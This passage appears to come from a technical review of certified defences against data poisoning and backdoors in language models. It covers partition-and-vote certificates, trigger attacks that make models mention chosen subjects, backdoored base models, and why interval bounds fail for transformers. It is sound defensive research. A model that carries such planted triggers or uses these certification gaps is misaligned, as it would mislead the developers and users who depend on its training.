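Ghitu and Wicker tested TPA on an assistant that has to call the right software tool. They divided 50,000 examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights, on each partition. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The certificate had to rule out every other valid tool call.

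| Training | Correct tool | Median certified budget | Time per response on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers adapted | 67% | 249 changes | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 changes | About 25 seconds |

The 249 changes are 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and close to the maximum of 250 for 500 votes. However, if only two calls receive votes, the printed TPA formula gives 250 for every split of the 500 votes, while the true number for a split of 300 to 200 is 51. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the median isn't evidence that the models nearly agreed.

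The comparison also leaves out a single model tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much partitioning reduced accuracy. The delay comes from running the models one after another. With enough processors to run them in parallel, a response would again take about 0.3 seconds but would still require 500 times as much computation.

Another experiment used preference tuning, in which a model is shown pairs of responses and learns which one people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset on helpful and harmless answers into 20 partitions and tuned three models on each. The table gives the share of prompts whose first token they could certify, and the average number of tokens certified from the start of a response. For validity, they tried to rule out the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers.

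| Model | Guarantee and method | First token, 1 change | First token, 5 changes | First token, 9 changes | Tokens, 1 change | Tokens, 5 changes | Tokens, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, DPA | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| | Stability, with run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
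| Gemma2-2B | Stability, DPA | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| | Stability, with run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, DPA | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| | Stability, with run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| | Validity, TPA | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

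Even against a single change, the stable part of a response is only six to eight tokens long, which is less than a sentence. The first token is especially important because many attacks on a model's safety training replace the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer. The models also chose their tokens with some randomness, and DPA's proof holds only if the developer keeps that randomness fixed.

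With collective certificates over groups of 100 prompts, first-token validity at nine changes rose to between 92.6% and 99.0%. These figures assume that the software followed the paper's proof, because the printed optimization problem differs from it. The proof treats models that already vote for the harmful token as impossible to switch, but the printed problem instead treats models that do not yet vote for it as impossible to switch.

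Ghitu and Wicker also ran real attacks. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as a company. They measured success as the increase in such mentions over a model trained on clean data. At the higher of two randomness settings, the Tesla attack had a success rate of 48.9% on a single OLMo model and 5.7% on the ensemble. For the immigration attack on Qwen, the rate fell from 40.5% on a single model to 2.9% on the ensemble.

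The certificates can't explain this drop, because 10% poison almost certainly reaches all 20 partitions. The drop may have occurred because each base model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would fit the finding that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. Each base model also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less of everything. Testing a single model after 250 steps on the full dataset would help separate these explanations.

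### The trusted base model

All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained network. If that network had contained a backdoor, every model could have inherited it. A unanimous vote for the attacker's choice would then have received the largest possible certificate. The certificates for fine-tuning therefore do not protect against the pretraining attack of Souly and colleagues.

The pretrained model may also come from an attacker who controlled its training directly. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, where the victim runs the training. Such an attacker can change the loss function as well as the data, so no budget of changed examples can describe the attack. Developers have to establish trust in the base model by other means. *Shifting from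 Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends cryptographic signatures and records of where datasets and saved models came from, but describes preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines as an open challenge.

Triggers in the prompt are another gap. Ghitu and Wicker limit the attacker to changing training data and do not separately model the ability to add a trigger to the prompt. As with DPA on images, their certificate covers only the prompt the ensemble receives, not the same prompt with a different trigger or none.

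Other researchers have certified text models against triggers, but for narrower tasks. Ghitu and Wicker describe TextGuard, a 2023 method by Pei and colleagues that uses partitions and majority votes to protect text classifiers against trigger words. They also cite a 2025 method by He and colleagues that certifies language models against backdoors by randomizing the text. They note that neither method deals with poisoned training data in text generation, where each output token becomes part of the next input.

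### What training bounds for a transformer would require

The largest AGT experiments on poisoning trained only small parts of a network. Sosnin and colleagues came closest to a language model in a privacy experiment on film reviews. GPT-2, an early language model, turned each review into a fixed list of numbers, and AGT bounded the training of a small network on those lists. No one appears to have published a version of AGT that bounds the training of a transformer.

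The number of poisoned documents would not be the main obstacle. A full training run of the 6.9-billion-weight model in the language-switching experiment used about 142,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly across these batches, the chance that at least one batch contains three or more is about 0.013%. Under the probabilistic threat model that Sosnin and colleagues suggest, AGT would therefore need to allow for only two poisoned documents per batch.

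Training length is a much bigger problem, because AGT's intervals keep widening. Even if their width grew by only 0.1% per step, 142,000 steps would multiply it by more than $10^{61}$. The network's depth would loosen the bounds further.

Transformers contain operations that suit intervals badly. In attention, the network gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and AGT knows only that each score lies between $-5$ and $5$. A token has the greatest weight when its own score is 5 and all the others are $-5$:

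$$\frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-10}} \approx 0.957.$$

Plain interval arithmetic gives all 1,000 tokens this upper bound, so the bounds add up to 957 instead of 1. If the values being averaged lie between $-1$ and $1$, their average must as well, but the computed interval could reach from $-957$ to $957$. A special rule for weighted averages could prevent this error, but the scores would still be hard to bound tightly because they are products of quantities that all depend on uncertain weights.

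Cross-entropy makes the bounds at the output layer much looser for a large language model than for a ten-class classifier. With 50,000 tokens and outputs between $-5$ and $5$, the upper bound on each token's probability is about 0.31, so the bounds add up to more than 15,000, while the actual probabilities add up to 1.

Division is also a problem. AGT's interval rules don't include it, because the result is unbounded if the divisor's interval contains zero. Transformers usually divide each layer's values by a measure of their spread. Adam, an optimizer widely used to train them, divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of their squares, plus a tiny constant such as $10^{-8}$. Suppose the average gradient lies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ and the square root between 0 and 0.01. Treating the two as independent gives bounds of plus or minus one million on the ratio.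 Adam's real steps are never more than a few times the learning rate, so a developer would again need a rule that uses the relationship between the two quantities. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* notes that an exact program can include Adam, but this requires more variables and constraints.

Memory also limits AGT, which bounds the gradient of each training example separately. For a model with 13 billion weights, the bounds for one document would be 26 billion numbers.

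Tuning only a few layers removes some of these difficulties. If the developer freezes the rest of the network and trusts the text of the examples, the inputs to the tuned layers are known exactly, and the bounds don't have to pass through the frozen layers. But tuning the last three layers of a transformer would still involve attention, and LoRA would involve multiplying two uncertain trained matrices. The easiest case is a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, for example one that flags harmful messages. AGT can already handle this, but it would protect only the classifier and not the language model.

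### Attackers who react during training

Some components of this kind learn continuously from user feedback, so an attacker can watch the model change and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies simple learners against such an attacker. At each step, the learner receives one example, which comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$ and from honest users otherwise.

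Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $\theta'$ the weights after the next update, $z$ the attacker's example and $\ell(\theta)$ the damage that the attacker wants to maximize. For any function $\lambda$ of the weights, Bose and colleagues prove that the average damage over the long run is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\; \Bigl( \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \Bigr).$$

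The changes in $\lambda$ cancel when summed over many steps, except for its first and last values. The effect of those two values on the average fades with time, leaving only the average damage. The developer has to find a $\lambda$ that makes the bound small.

Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new number. Honest users always send 0, the attacker can send any number $z$ up to 1, and the damage is the estimate $\theta$. The expected next estimate is $(1-\eta)\theta + \eta\epsilon z$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expression in brackets simplifies to $\epsilon z$, which is at most $\epsilon$. If 5% of the numbers come from the attacker ($\epsilon = 0.05$), the long-run average of the estimate can't exceed 0.05, however the attacker reacts.

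Bose and colleagues derived such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested one on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. Their reward model was linear and predicted helpfulness ratings from features computed by BERT, an older language model. They left deep networks to future work.

AGT also covers attackers who adapt, as long as they tamper with at most $n$ examples per batch. However, AGT, DPA and the method of Bose and colleagues all assume that the attacker doesn't influence the honest data. This assumption may not hold when users rate a chatbot's answers. Poisoned feedback can change what the chatbot writes, so honest users rate different answers than they otherwise would have. A few malicious ratings could therefore alter far more training examples than the budget allows.
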